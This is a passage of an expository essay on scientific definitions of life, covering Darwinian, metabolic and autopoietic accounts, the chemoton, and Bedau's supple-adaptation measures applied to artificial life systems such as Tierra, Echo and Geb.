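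But the definition does not include that requirement. Joyce told Mullen that the laboratory had made a self-sustained chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution, with all the necessary information inside it. He explained that it was not life because the "capable" part of the definition needed expanding. So by Joyce's own account, the RNA enzymes satisfy the definition as worded without being alive. This kind of exception would defeat a theoretical definition but not a working one. Benner's reading of "self-sustaining" might exclude the enzymes, since people have to keep supplying the pieces, and Walker says most people reject test-tube evolution for this reason. But that reading would also exclude the domestic silk moth, which cannot survive without human care.

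A ribozyme that built RNA from shorter pieces could pass on more information than one that joins two ready-made halves. *How Strong Is the Case for the RNA World?* reports that in 2001 the best such ribozyme could extend a strand by 14 letters. By 2013 one could make strands of more than 200 letters, longer than itself, but it could not copy its own sequence. *A small polymerase ribozyme that can synthesize itself and its complementary strand* (Gianni, Kwok and colleagues, 2026) describes QT45, a ribozyme only 45 letters long that comes much closer to copying itself. It builds RNA from three-letter pieces in slightly alkaline ice. It can make its complementary strand, which serves as a template for new copies, from a random mixture of these pieces, and it can make a copy of itself from a chosen set.

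Each reaction yielded only about 0.2 per cent in 72 days, so QT45 is far below the growth rate of Lincoln and Joyce's enzymes. It also copies about 94 per cent of the letters correctly when making the complementary strand. If errors are independent, only about one full strand in 15 would be free of them. But QT45's small size matters for the RNA-world account. Joyce had calculated that one copy of every possible 40-letter RNA would weigh 27 kilograms, which made a chance origin implausible unless many sequences could replicate. Gianni and colleagues found QT45 by searching random sequences, and they take this to suggest that RNA-copying ribozymes are more common than researchers had thought.

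### Waiting for evolution

Even if the definition is correct, it may be hard to use. Cleland and Chyba asked how long a lander on another planet would have to wait for a system to show that it could evolve, and under what conditions. Benner read them as arguing that the definition is useless to explorers. Their claim was weaker. They said this objection was not decisive and that future work might make the definition easier to apply.

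Benner replies that a lander can look for molecules with the structure that evolution requires, without having to watch anything evolve. A genetic molecule must be able to change its sequence without changing its general physical behaviour. Most molecules cannot do this. In sickle-cell disease, for example, replacing a single amino acid makes a soluble protein clump together. DNA avoids this problem because its backbone has a negative charge on every repeating unit. These charges keep single strands extended and affect the molecule's behaviour far more than the order of its bases does. Benner therefore argues that any genetic molecule in water must have a repeating charge in its backbone.

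This gives engineers something specific to look for, so the definition can guide a search in a way that a list of life's features on Earth might not. But it applies only to life in water and depends on Benner being right about the chemistry. Finding such a molecule would show that evolution was possible there, but scientists would still need evidence that it had happened. Walker, writing some years after Benner, judged that the definition had not yet enabled anyone to design new instruments for finding alien life.

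### Benner's defence and life that does not evolve

Critics also imagine life that does not evolve by natural selection. Cleland and Chyba describe cells made of protein that metabolise and divide before any molecule can copy itself exactly. They doubt that anyone who discovered such cells would call them lifeless just because a definition excluded them.

Benner agrees that scientists would immediately revise the definition if they met a clear exception, such as the talking beings of pure energy in science fiction. He would not revise it now because he does not believe such beings could exist. In his view, the definition includes a theory about which kinds of life are possible, namely that anything with the attributes of life will be chemical and will have come about through Darwinian evolution. He calls this combination a "definition-theory".

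On this view, an imagined counterexample does not refute the definition, because what someone can imagine may be physically impossible. The definition becomes a prediction about what scientists will find, and a real discovery could overturn it. This makes it more informative than a convention about how to use a word, but also less secure. Benner admits that the beliefs behind it come only from life on Earth. The philosopher Carol Cleland objected in a reply to Benner that a one-sentence definition cannot do what a scientific theory does.

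The defence is weaker against digital organisms than against beings of pure energy. In the short version of Benner's theory, living systems reproduce with errors that are themselves reproducible. Cleland (2022), in *Thoughts on Benner's "Life, the Universe, and the Scientific Method"*, points out that people have already built such systems on computers. Benner therefore cannot dismiss them as impossible and needs a separate argument that life must be chemical.

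Benner also argues that if people learn to choose beneficial mutations for their children, human evolution will no longer be purely Darwinian, and that we would then no longer count as life under the definition. He need not concede this, because people who edited their genes would still undergo random mutations and be capable of Darwinian evolution, even if they mostly prevented it.

### The mule

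The sterile mule is a more ordinary problem. It failed the evolution criterion in Farmer and Belin's list, and Cleland and Chyba raise the same difficulty for the Darwinian definition. *The essence of life* extends the objection to fertile animals, since only lineages evolve, not individuals. Joyce answers that the definition describes systems, which covers the mule in much the same way as Farmer and Belin's allowance for related organisms.

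*The essence of life* proposes separate definitions for a form of life, which evolves, and for an individual living thing. Cleland and Chyba had already asked that anyone who draws such a distinction show that it does more than rescue the Darwinian definition. Biologists have a good reason to draw it, since they must distinguish what populations do from what individuals do whether or not they want to define life. But the distinction leaves open what makes an individual alive. Belonging to an evolving system cannot be enough, because a mule that has died still has the same parents and genes. A vet can tell whether a mule is alive by checking its breathing and heartbeat, without knowing whether its relatives can evolve.

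## Metabolism-first definitions

Metabolism-first definitions base life on metabolism, the chemical processes by which an organism gets energy and builds and repairs its body. A vet who listens to a mule's breathing and heartbeat is checking for signs of these processes. Because the definitions apply to individual organisms, a mule counts as alive even though it is sterile. The problem with these definitions is that many lifeless things also take in energy and keep themselves going.

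### Schrödinger and the second law

The physicist Erwin Schrödinger gave the best-known early version in *What Is Life?* (1944). According to the second law of thermodynamics, an isolated system tends towards equilibrium, a state of maximum entropy (roughly, disorder) in which nothing further happens. A cup of coffee cools to room temperature and stays there, but a mouse in the same room stays warm for years. It can do this because it is not isolated. It takes in usable energy as food and gives off heat and waste, which keeps its own entropy low while raising that of its surroundings. Schrödinger described organisms as feeding on negative entropy, which he thought they did through metabolism.

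Bedau saw two strengths in this account. First, it explains why a crystal does not seem alive, since a crystal exchanges molecules with its surroundings only at its edge. Second, anything physical that persists despite the second law of thermodynamics apparently needs some kind of metabolism, which would make metabolism at least a necessary condition for life.

Maintaining a structure through a flow of energy or matter does not seem sufficient for life. A candle flame keeps its shape by burning a steady supply of fuel. A whirlpool above a drain lasts as long as water flows through it. In a convection cell, warm fluid rises, cools and sinks in a loop as long as something heats it from below. The chemist Ilya Prigogine called such things dissipative structures. Rennard notes that scientists now widely agree that organisms are dissipative structures too, but adds that many other dissipative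 structures are plainly inert.

Bedau did not think these examples refuted Schrödinger, because if metabolism explained the most characteristic features of living things, we might have to accept that flames share what is essential to life. But he doubted that metabolism could explain those features. His doubt seems right, because an energy flow found in both whirlpools and whales cannot explain the features that only the whales have. Most later definitions in this tradition therefore require an energy flow and also something that a flame does not do, such as making its own boundary, storing energy or copying a record of itself.

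### Autopoiesis

The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela added self-production. They called it autopoiesis, from the Greek for "self-making". Varela, Maturana and Uribe (1974), in *Autopoiesis*, define an autopoietic system as a network of processes that produces components, where the components meet two conditions:

- They take part in the same network of processes that produced them.
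- They make the network a distinct unit in the space where they exist.

A cell meets both conditions because its reactions make the enzymes that drive them and the membrane that keeps those enzymes together. A ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, does not meet both, because other ribosomes build the proteins it contains.

A flame arguably meets the first condition, because burning produces the heat and the short-lived reactive molecules that keep the fuel burning. But it builds no boundary; its edge is just where the burning stops. Whirlpools and convection cells do not even make their own molecules. Rennard nevertheless counts Bénard cells, the regular convection cells that form in a thin heated layer of liquid, as autopoietic, and concludes that autopoiesis is not enough for life. Counting them as autopoietic seems to be a mistake, since the liquid was there before the pattern.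 Bich and Arnellos, in *Autopoiesis, Autonomy and Organizational Biology*, hold that autopoiesis requires self-production, which Bénard cells lack.

Reproduction and evolution are not part of the definition. Varela and colleagues argue that a unit must exist before it can reproduce, and that evolution requires reproduction. The first cells may have reproduced by accident, when an outside force broke a cell in two. If the self-producing network extended throughout the cell, each half could carry on by itself. Any change that made breakage more likely would then tend to spread.

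This is a plausible order of events, but it does not show that life began with the first step. Someone who prefers the Darwinian definition can accept the whole sequence and still say that the early cells were not yet alive.

### The 1974 computer model

Varela and colleagues illustrated their definition with a computer simulation, which was also one of the first artificial chemistries. It takes place on a two-dimensional grid. Each position is either empty or holds one of three kinds of particle: substrate, which is plentiful, catalysts, which are few, and links, which are absent at the start. The particles move at random and follow a few rules:

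- **Production:** when two neighbouring substrate particles lie next to a catalyst, they can combine into one link, which leaves a hole. Each catalyst makes at most one link per time step.
- **Bonding:** a link can bond with up to two others, so links form unbranched chains. The chains cannot bend more sharply than a right angle.
- **Decay:** every link, bonded or free, has the same small chance of breaking down into substrate at each step.
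- **Movement:** substrate can pass through a single layer of bonded links, but catalysts and free links cannot. Bonded links do not move at all.

A run starts with a catalyst surrounded by substrate. The catalyst produces links, and the links bond into chains. Sometimes a chain closes around the catalyst and becomes a membrane. Substrate still drifts in through it, so the catalyst keeps making links, which are now trapped inside. When a link in the membrane decays, it leaves a gap. If a free link drifts into the gap and bonds there before the catalyst escapes, the membrane closes again. Over time, all the links in the membrane may be replaced while the enclosure lasts.

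The membrane and the production process depend on each other, because the catalyst supplies links for the membrane and the membrane keeps the links near enough to repair it. Varela and colleagues point out that if all movement stopped while the membrane was closed, the particles would keep their arrangement, but the result would be a crystal, not an autopoietic unit.

The process works only if each link's chance of decay is below about 0.01 per step. The smallest closed membrane with any space inside has about ten links, so at that rate it loses one about every ten steps. A longer membrane loses links faster, but repairs do not speed up to match, so decay also limits how large the enclosure can grow.

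In the 1990s the engineer Barry McMullin tried to rebuild the model from its published description and found significant discrepancies between that description and the published results (McMullin 1997). Varela then gave him part of the original, unpublished FORTRAN program, which contained an interaction that no description of the model had mentioned. *Rediscovering Computational Autopoiesis* (McMullin and Varela 1997) calls this interaction chain-based bond inhibition and reports that it is critical to the result. It prevents a free link from bonding while it is next to an intact stretch of chain. Without this rule, links trapped inside the membrane tend to bond with each other, and because bonded links cannot move, they are no longer available to repair the membrane when a gap opens.

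The rebuilt model worked once McMullin and Varela restored the missing rule, so the omission does not count against the definition. But the model was meant to show how little self-maintenance requires, and for more than twenty years the published rules lacked one that the model needed.

There is also some doubt about whether the model fits the definition. Varela and colleagues end their paper with a six-step test for autopoiesis. The fifth step is to check whether the system's own interactions produce the components of its boundary, and the model passes. The sixth is to check the same for all the other components, but nothing in the model produces the catalyst, whereas a real cell has to make its own enzymes. The model passes this step only because the test exempts permanent components that are needed to produce others. A blog post, *keywords spatial, autopoiesis* (2002), reproduces remarks,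 apparently McMullin's, which suggest that even this model should not count as properly autopoietic, although its designers built it as the standard example.

### Gánti's chemoton

The Hungarian chemical engineer Tibor Gánti worked on the same problem independently. In 1971 he published a model of a minimal living system, later named the chemoton, which he developed over the following decades. It has three subsystems, each of which makes more of itself:

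- A metabolic cycle takes in nutrients and releases waste. Each turn doubles the cycle's own molecules and also yields raw materials for the template and the membrane.
- A template, a long chain molecule, copies itself by lining up building blocks from the cycle. Each block that joins the new chain releases a by-product.
- A membrane encloses the other two. Its raw material can join it only after reacting with the by-product of template copying.

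Because of this last reaction, the three subsystems have to grow together. The membrane can grow only while the template is copying itself, which requires the cycle to be running. This coupling also leads to division. When the membrane's area has doubled, filling it as a sphere would take about 2.8 times the original volume, but the contents have only doubled, so the membrane buckles. It can then split into two spheres of the original size, which together have exactly twice the original area and volume.

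Gánti separated the criteria that every living individual must meet from those that matter only for the living world as a whole. Individuals need unity, metabolism, stability and a subsystem that carries information. Growth, reproduction and the capacity to evolve are "potential" criteria, which some individuals can lack. On this account, a sterile mule is alive until its metabolism stops. Cleland and Chyba had asked for this kind of distinction, which specifies what makes an individual alive.

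The chemoton is also a stricter standard than autopoiesis because it requires a template. The protein cells that Cleland and Chyba imagined could be autopoietic, but without a template they would not be chemotons. The template's role in the basic model is modest, however. It does not specify any enzymes, and it affects the rest of the system mainly through how much material its copying uses and how long the copying takes.

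In 1974, Varela and colleagues thought chemists could already attempt a molecular version of autopoiesis. They suggested a liposome, a bubble of fatty membrane, whose lipids formed only under the conditions inside it. Chemists have since made partial versions. *On the Origins of Life* (2025) describes a cycle built by Alessandro Fracassi and colleagues in which a chemical fuel activates fatty acids. These combine with simpler lipids to make phospholipids, the main material of cell membranes, which assemble into membranes by themselves. Without fuel, the phospholipids break down into the starting materials, and the cycle can restart. This gives the membrane the constant turnover that autopoiesis requires. To be autopoietic, the membrane would also have to provide the conditions for making its own lipids, and a chemoton would also need a template.

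### Boden's three senses of metabolism

Whether a program could be alive under a metabolic definition depends on what "metabolism" means. Boden (1999), in *Is Metabolism Necessary?*, distinguishes three senses, each more demanding than the last.

In the weakest sense, a thing metabolises if it could not exist or persist without energy. Programs qualify, since they vanish when someone unplugs the computer. Flames and whirlpools also qualify. Boden denies that volcanoes metabolise but also says that they would not exist without huge amounts of energy, so this sense does not seem to exclude them.

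In the intermediate sense of metabolism, an individual has its own supply of energy, which it spends on its activities and has to replenish. Many artificial life programs include animals that gain energy by eating and lose it by fighting or mating, but this energy is only a number in the program. Some robots have a real energy supply. Around 1950 the neurophysiologist Grey Walter built two mechanical "tortoises", Elmer and Elsie, which moved about the floor and interrupted their other activities to recharge their batteries. If metabolism in this sense were enough for life, the tortoises would count as alive.

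Boden thinks that neither sense is what biologists mean by metabolism, because neither covers how the body is made and maintained. In the strongest sense, an organism uses and budgets energy to build and maintain its own body as well as to act. It has to make new molecules, store energy for when none is available, and get rid of waste. Elmer and Elsie do none of this. Boden concludes that present robots are not alive and that life in software is impossible. An artificial organism with an unfamiliar biochemistry could still be alive if its metabolism were real.

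Boden's main example is *Creatures*, a 1990s computer game in which players raise animals called norns. Each norn has its own genes, a network of about 1,000 simulated neurons, and a body chemistry with 255 substances that react, decay and affect its behaviour. Steve Grand, the main designer, considered norns a primitive form of life. Boden replies that the game simulates glucose metabolism without containing any glucose.

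Defenders of strong artificial life reply that computers are physical and use real energy, so programs depend on the material world. They also hold that the criteria for life are abstract and do not depend on any particular material. Boden attributes this reply to Langton and Ray. Ray already treated processor time as the counterpart of energy. A future program might use it to detect and repair damage to its own code, which would be a kind of bodily maintenance in the computer's memory.

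Boden thinks this reply assumes an abstract account of life from the start. But the same objection applies to the strongest sense of metabolism, which includes physical embodiment by definition. Boden prefers this sense because advances in biochemistry have reinforced our everyday belief that metabolism is essential to life. But that biochemistry all comes from life on Earth, and strong artificial life is a claim about life in general.

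The 1974 model raises the same issue. Its unit satisfies the definition "in the space in which the components exist", which is a grid. Varela and colleagues wrote that the phenomenon was the same whether or not the space was physical, and that an autopoietic system is a living system. Together these claims seem to imply that the simulated cell was alive. Maturana and Varela did not accept this. In a book first published in Spanish in 1972, they had already defined life as autopoiesis "in the physical space", a condition that excludes software.

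Autopoiesis and Boden's strongest sense of metabolism also differ on whether some organisms are alive. Boden would still call a frozen spore alive if its metabolism had stopped completely but could restart. For Maturana and Varela, an interruption of autopoiesis is death, so a revived spore would have died and come back to life. They also described all living things as cognitive systems, which Boden rejects as confusing. Some accounts of agency, like autopoiesis, start from self-maintenance.

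### Did metabolism come first?

"Metabolism first" is also the name of the theory that networks of chemical reactions came before self-copying molecules. How life began is a separate question from how to define it. Someone could believe that metabolism came first but that nothing was alive until evolution started, or that RNA came first but was not alive until it had a metabolism.

The theory needs such networks to evolve, or else to have lasted until something that could evolve appeared among them. Doron Lancet's group proposed a model of how they might evolve, called GARD. It describes droplets of lipid-like molecules that carry no sequences. What a droplet passes on is its composition, meaning how many molecules of each type it contains. The number of molecules of type i, written nᵢ, changes at the rate

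dnᵢ/dt = (kᵢρᵢN − k₋ᵢnᵢ)(1 + (1/N) Σⱼ βᵢⱼnⱼ)

The first bracket is the rate at which molecules join, minus the rate at which they leave. N is the size of the droplet, ρᵢ is the concentration of type i outside it, and kᵢ and k₋ᵢ are the basic rates of joining and leaving. The second bracket is the effect of catalysis, where βᵢⱼ is how much molecules of type j speed up the exchange of type i. A droplet splits when it reaches a certain size. Some compositions favour the molecules they already contain, so these compositions reappear generation after generation.

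Vasas, Szathmáry and Santos (2010), in *Lack of evolvability in self-sustaining autocatalytic networks constraints metabolism-first scenarios*, tested whether selection could act on these droplets. Their first test used ten types of molecule, and each droplet grew from three molecules to six, then split in half. This allows 220 starting compositions, few enough to calculate how common each would be in the long run. They then made droplets that more closely resembled a chosen target grow faster.

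Selection made little difference. A target that ranked 196th out of 220 became about 21 per cent more common but stayed near the bottom. When the target already ranked fifth, the population's growth rate rose by 24 per cent, but the target became only 3.6 per cent more common and the order of the top 24 did not change. With 100 types of molecule and a population of 1,500 droplets, the results were almost the same with selection as without it.

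This is because droplets copy themselves too inaccurately. The most common composition arose more often from other compositions splitting unevenly than from its own reproduction, so favoring it also favored its competitors. Sequence copying is different because small errors are more likely than large ones, so most offspring stay close to their parent. Vasas and colleagues concluded that the result counts against metabolism-first theories, though they allowed that early metabolic systems could have provided a stable environment in which sequence-copying molecules later evolved.

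Omer Markovitch and Lancet replied in 2012 that the study had used a single set of catalytic values and that most of its targets did not reproduce reliably in the first place. When they simulated many networks and selected for clusters of stable compositions, a large share of the networks responded to selection. The response was stronger where molecules mainly catalysed other types rather than their own.

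In *Evolution before genes*, Vasas, Fernando and colleagues (2012) found a different kind of network that selection could act on. Their co-author Stuart Kauffman had originally proposed that sets of molecules that catalyse one another's formation could evolve without genes. The simulations used chain molecules that join and break apart. Kauffman's original networks always settled into the same state, so there was no variation for selection to act on. Adding molecules that inhibited others produced several stable states, but selection still could not hold a population in any one of them.

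The approach that worked allowed rare reactions without a catalyst and enclosed the networks in compartments that grew and divided. Occasionally one of these reactions produced a molecule that started a new self-sustaining loop. A compartment could pass this loop on to its offspring, or lose it by chance when it divided. Networks with the loop grew faster and normally dominated, but giving the others an advantage of just 1 per cent reversed this.

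Such inheritance is very limited. Only five of 460 runs produced a lasting new loop. Each loop is either present or absent, so it carries one bit of heritable information, while each freely varying letter of RNA carries two. Vasas and colleagues therefore doubted that these networks could support open-ended evolution. They also acknowledged that no known random mixture of chain molecules catalyses reactions as often as their model requires.

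The groups did not reach agreement about GARD. In *Primordial evolvability* (2015), Vasas, Fernando and colleagues maintained that GARD cannot evolve "despite all attempts to show the contrary". In their analysis, molecules that get strong catalytic help from others come to dominate the droplets but give no help in return, so the loops needed for stable inheritance break down. They argued that open-ended evolution needs reactions that make and break chemical bonds, whereas the molecules in GARD only join and leave a droplet.

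None of this refutes a metabolic definition of life. Maturana and Varela could call a self-maintaining droplet alive whether or not its descendants evolved, as long as it made its own boundary. They would not have counted Kauffman's networks in a test tube as alive, because the glass sets the boundary. But if self-maintaining systems cannot evolve much without templates, self-maintenance alone will not account for the adaptations of living things, which were a large part of what Bedau wanted explained.

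### Joining metabolism to evolution

Kepa Ruiz-Mirazo, Juli Peretó and Alvaro Moreno tried to combine the two traditions in *A Universal Definition of Life* (2004). They defined a living being as an autonomous system with open-ended evolutionary capacities. By autonomy they meant, roughly, that a system uses flows of matter and energy to build and maintain itself, and controls its exchanges with its surroundings to do so. NASA's definition also combines self-sustenance with evolution, but Joyce took "self-sustaining" to concern where the information comes from, while Ruiz-Mirazo and colleagues meant something closer to metabolism by autonomy.

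They argued that any system meeting both conditions must have an active, selectively permeable membrane, molecules that store and transfer energy, and two kinds of large molecule that depend on each other: catalysts, like proteins, and molecules that store information, like DNA. It is hard for one molecule to do both jobs well, because good catalysts fold into particular shapes, while a good store of information is easy to copy whatever its sequence. When separate molecules do the two jobs, the stored information can vary freely while the catalysts carry out the chemistry, and the organisms can keep becoming more complex.

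The definition handles most of the test cases well. Flames and crystals fail both conditions. Viruses do not maintain themselves, and Lincoln and Joyce's RNA enzymes have neither a membrane nor a metabolism. The mule is a slightly harder case because it cannot found a lineage, but its cells inherited the right sort of catalysts and records from ancestors that evolved. An organism in an RNA world, where RNA serves as both catalyst and record, would not be fully alive.

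Combining the definitions does not settle the dispute, though, because the two sides disagree about cases that meet only one condition. Varela and colleagues would call a self-maintaining cell with no records alive. Ray would say the same of a program that evolved without a metabolism. Ruiz-Mirazo and colleagues exclude both, so each side has a new reason to object. Their definition also relies on the term "autonomy", and Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007) report in *Autonomy* that artificial life researchers have no agreed definition of it.

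Definitions that combine metabolism with evolution can still disagree about viruses, the most familiar borderline case. In *Varieties of Living Things*, Dupré and O'Malley (2009) argue that life arises at the intersection of lineage and metabolism, when things that form lineages collaborate in metabolism. The collaborators need not each have a metabolism of their own. A virus forms lineages and takes part in the metabolism of the cell it infects, so it can share in life on this view, whereas Ruiz-Mirazo and colleagues exclude it.

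The best argument for the 2004 definition is that its two conditions may be connected. If a self-maintaining system can become complex only by keeping records, and useful records can accumulate only through evolution, then the two conditions depend on each other, and the definition begins to look like the explanation of life's features that Bedau wanted. Chemists can test parts of this argument. In *Selection for photocatalytic function through Darwinian evolution of synthetic self replicators*, Liu, Markovitch and colleagues (2024) kept self-copying molecules in a reactor that constantly washed them out, so only those that copied themselves fast enough remained. Some variants activated a helper molecule that used light to speed up the production of their own raw materials, and selection favoured these variants. A simple metabolic ability therefore affected which replicators survived, although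 the experimenters supplied the building blocks, and the system was enclosed by the reactor rather than a membrane.

Results like this can show how far metabolism and heredity help each other. They would not settle whether to call a cell alive if it repaired itself for years and adjusted to changes around it but had nothing to pass on. Varela and colleagues would count it as alive and Ruiz-Mirazo and colleagues would not, even if they agreed about all its chemistry.

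## Life as supple adaptation

Metabolic definitions start from the single organism and what keeps it going, whereas Bedau started from the process that produces organisms. In 1996 he proposed that living things share a link to supple adaptation, the continuing production of new kinds of adaptive response to new kinds of challenge. An arms race between predators and prey is a simple example, because each new defence gives the predators a new problem. A thermostat's responses are not supple in this sense, because it always responds the same way to the same sort of change.

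A response counts as adaptive only if it serves the goals of the thing that adapts, and the most basic goal is survival. If a clam's shell cracks, repairing it is adaptive, but letting the soft tissue ooze out is not. Water running downhill follows every change in the landscape, but it has no goals, so Bedau does not count this as adaptation. His definition of life therefore relies on the idea that things can have goals of their own, which he admitted is controversial and defended in other papers.

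### The two tiers

In 1998 Bedau gave the definition in two clauses. Something is alive if and only if it is one of the following:

- a system undergoing supple adaptation
- something that such a system explains in the right way

The systems in the first clause are the primary form of life, and they include evolving populations, ecosystems and ultimately the whole biosphere. Organisms, organs and cells fall under the second clause. They are alive in a secondary sense, usually because an adapting system created and sustains them.

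Bedau meant his second clause to cover individuals such as the mule. They had been a problem for both the textbook lists and NASA's definition, because only populations evolve.

Bedau's theory required him to claim that a population is itself alive, and more fundamentally so than its members. He thought this was probably the most controversial part of the theory. One might object that a population is the wrong sort of thing to be alive. Bedau replied that facts about populations can explain facts about individuals, and that if the best explanation of life conflicts with our standard examples, we should change the examples.

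### Adaptation and natural selection

Bedau treated supple adaptation as the same process that Ray and others called open-ended evolution, but he considered natural selection neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

Selection alone is not enough for supple adaptation, because it often stops producing anything new. For example, engineers design circuits and schedule factory work with genetic algorithms, which breed candidate solutions and keep the best. Because the goal is fixed, the population settles on a good solution, and later mutations produce only trivial variants of it. For adaptation to continue, the criteria for success have to keep changing. An outside change in the environment can change them, but so can evolution itself, because much of each organism's environment consists of other organisms. When one organism evolves a new behaviour, its neighbours adapt to it, which changes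 the conditions the first one faces.

Natural selection is not necessary for supple adaptation, because other mechanisms might also produce it. Bedau's examples were Lamarckian inheritance, in which parents pass on traits acquired during their lives, and Hebbian learning, in which connections between nerve cells that are active together grow stronger. He left open whether a finished theory should accept every such mechanism or only natural selection.

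The NASA panel required only that a system be capable of evolution, whereas Bedau required supple adaptation to actually happen. In his view, a system that could adapt supplely but never does has the potential to be alive but is not. He allowed pauses, provided that new adaptations follow each one.

Bedau's main argument for the theory is that it explains why the features on Mayr's list occur together. Selection produces complex organisation and genetic programs in organisms related by descent. Chance variation makes organisms diverse and unpredictable, and early accidents that later evolution could not undo may explain their unusual chemistry. Part of this explanation is trivial, since Mayr's list already included natural selection and common descent. Ordinary Darwinian evolution would explain the other features even if it eventually stopped producing new adaptations. The argument therefore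 supports evolutionary definitions in general more than it supports the requirement that adaptation never stop.

The theory also implies that primary life comes in degrees, because systems can adapt more or less supplely. Individual organisms mostly either have the right connection to such a system or don't, so a flea is as alive as a cow. Viruses and dormant spores are borderline because their connections are unusual. A virus depends on other organisms to reproduce, and a dormant spore has temporarily stopped taking part in the process.

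Supple adaptation is a pattern of interactions that does not require any particular material, so Bedau saw no reason it could not happen in a computer. He therefore accepted strong artificial life in principle, while Boden rejected it. To find out whether any existing program qualified, Bedau needed a way to measure supple adaptation.

### Usage counters

Ray had reported open-ended evolution in Tierra, but Bedau considered such reports anecdotal because they did not state what would count as open-ended. Bedau and the physicist Norman Packard developed a measure based on how much organisms use a trait. Each time an organism uses a trait, selection has a chance to act on that trait. If the trait persists through many uses, it is probably beneficial.

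The measure can apply to genes, behaviours or whole genotypes, which Bedau and Packard call components. Each component i has a usage counter, u(i,t), which records its total use up to time t. A genotype's counter increases at each step by the genotype's concentration, or share of the population. The usage distribution, U(t,u), is the number of counters that equal u at time t.

Suppose a population begins with only genotype A, and B and C later arise by mutation. The table gives each genotype's share of the population, with its usage counter in brackets.

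| Step | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 (1.0) | absent | absent |
| 2 | 0.7 (1.7) | 0.3 (0.3) | absent |
| 3 | 0.3 (2.0) | 0.4 (0.7) | 0.3 (0.3) |
| 4 | extinct | 0.3 (1.0) | 0.7 (1.0) |

At step 3 the counters are 2.0, 0.7 and 0.3, so U(3,2.0), U(3,0.7) and U(3,0.3) are each 1, and U is zero for every other value of u. At step 4, A has disappeared and the counters for B and C are both 1.0, so U(4,1.0) = 2. On a graph, each counter traces a rising line, which Bedau calls a wave. The lines for B and C are at the same height at step 4, but C's is more than twice as steep because C is taking over the population.

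Bedau graphed a run of Tierra this way. The ancestor's wave ended at about step 500, when a shorter program that copied itself faster replaced the ancestor. Parasites became common around step 3,500, and from then on the graph showed bundles of interwoven waves. The programs within each bundle differed only in instructions they never carried out. A new genotype appeared around step 15,000 and dominated the rest of the run.

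A high counter does not prove that a component is an adaptation. In the example above, A reaches 1.0 at the first step only because it has no competitors. A useless gene can also build up usage because it is linked to a useful one. Researchers therefore run the system again with selection switched off, so chance alone decides which components persist. Suppose new genotypes in such a run rarely passed 0.8. B and C both pass 0.8 at step 4, so they would probably be adaptations. Bedau used the term "vitality" for the rate at which new adaptations arise and persist in a system, and he suggested using it to measure how alive the system is.

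Bedau also tested the method on a model without natural selection, the economist Brian Arthur's bar problem. People decide each night whether to go to a bar that is enjoyable unless overcrowded. Each person has several rules for predicting attendance and follows whichever has worked best recently. When people picked their rules at random instead, the usage lines were nearly straight. When they picked by success, most of the lines alternated between steep and flat as rules went in and out of favour. Bedau saw supple adaptation in this pattern. But all the rules exist from the start, so it is doubtful that people produce new kinds of response by switching between them.

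### Echo and the fossil record

Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, used a simpler count to compare an artificial system with life on Earth. A component gains one unit for every step in which it exists, however common it is, so its activity, aᵢ(t), is just its age. They calculated three statistics:

- Diversity, D, is the number of components present.
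- Mean activity is their average age, (1/D) Σᵢ aᵢ(t).
- New activity adds up the ages that fall in a narrow band, just high enough to suggest adaptation, and divides the total by D.

At step 3 of the example, A, B and C have ages of 3, 2 and 1, so the diversity is 3 and the mean activity is 2.

The researchers called a statistic unbounded if its highest value kept growing at least in proportion to time. They then sorted systems into three classes.

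| Class | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no adaptive activity | bounded | zero | zero |
| 2: bounded activity | bounded | positive | bounded |
| 3: unbounded activity | unbounded | positive | bounded |

In class 3, total activity grows without limit because the number of components does.

The artificial system was Echo, which the computer scientist John Holland designed to show how selection creates complex structures. Its agents carry strings of letters that determine whether they fight, trade or mate when they meet. An agent copies itself once it has collected enough resources. Each run had a "neutral shadow" in which births and deaths happened at the same times and the mutation rate was the same, but the agents that reproduced or died were chosen at random.

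Echo never reached class 3. It was in class 1 when the mutation rate was close to zero, since there was usually only one genotype, and when the rate was close to one, since offspring almost never had their parents' genotype. It reached class 2 at moderate mutation rates if agents interacted often and the tax on their resources was fairly high. *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* reports that Tierra did not reach class 3 either.

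For life on Earth, the researchers used two fossil data sets going back to the Cambrian period, and both were in class 3. One covered 7,111 families of organisms from all kingdoms, and the other 3,358 families of marine animals.

Bedau suggested that a natural place to divide living from non-living systems is where supple adaptation rises above zero. By this standard, the class 2 runs of Echo were alive, if only slightly, because they kept producing new adaptations. A genotype may outlast its rivals because of a minor improvement, so Bedau could avoid this conclusion by requiring the responses to be significantly new. But then the statistics would not measure everything the definition requires.

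The comparison with the fossil record also has weaknesses. The fossils had no neutral shadow, so the researchers assumed that any family that left fossils must have been well adapted. They acknowledged that more fossils are available from recent periods than older ones, which can make diversity seem to grow faster than it did. They also compared genotypes in Echo with whole families in the fossil data.

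In *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution*, Maley pointed out that diversity on Earth cannot grow forever, if only because the planet has a limited number of molecules. In Maley's view, life is still in a growth phase, and artificial systems should be compared with it during their own growth phases.

Maley then built very simple models to see whether they could pass the test. In one, parasites with 32-bit genotypes spread across a grid of unchanging hosts, and a parasite could displace a neighbour if its bits matched the host's at least as well as the neighbour's did. When Maley stopped the model, with the grid half full, diversity and mean activity were still growing and new activity was positive, so Maley classed the model as unbounded. But Maley said nobody would be satisfied with it as an example of open-ended evolution, and concluded that the test must be missing something.

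In another of Maley's models, the hosts evolved too. Successful genotypes soon provoked a response that made them obsolete, so their average age was lower than in the neutral shadow. This is a serious problem for a measure based on age, because an arms race is Bedau's own example of supple adaptation. The faster each side responds to the other, the less time an adaptation has to build up activity.

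### Geb

In *Passing the ALife test* (2001), Channon reported that Geb was the first autonomous artificial system to reach class 3. He did not accept Maley's earlier claim, because Maley's model with fixed hosts had less new activity than its shadow and the one with evolving hosts had lower mean activity. He also objected that Maley had examined only the models' early growth.

Geb is a grid of 400 squares, each with room for one agent. An agent's genes contain rules for growing a neural network, which controls when the agent moves, turns, mates, or kills the one in front of it. Geb has no outside measure of success, so selection depends entirely on what the agents do to each other. The components Channon counted were parts of the growth rules that agents actually used.

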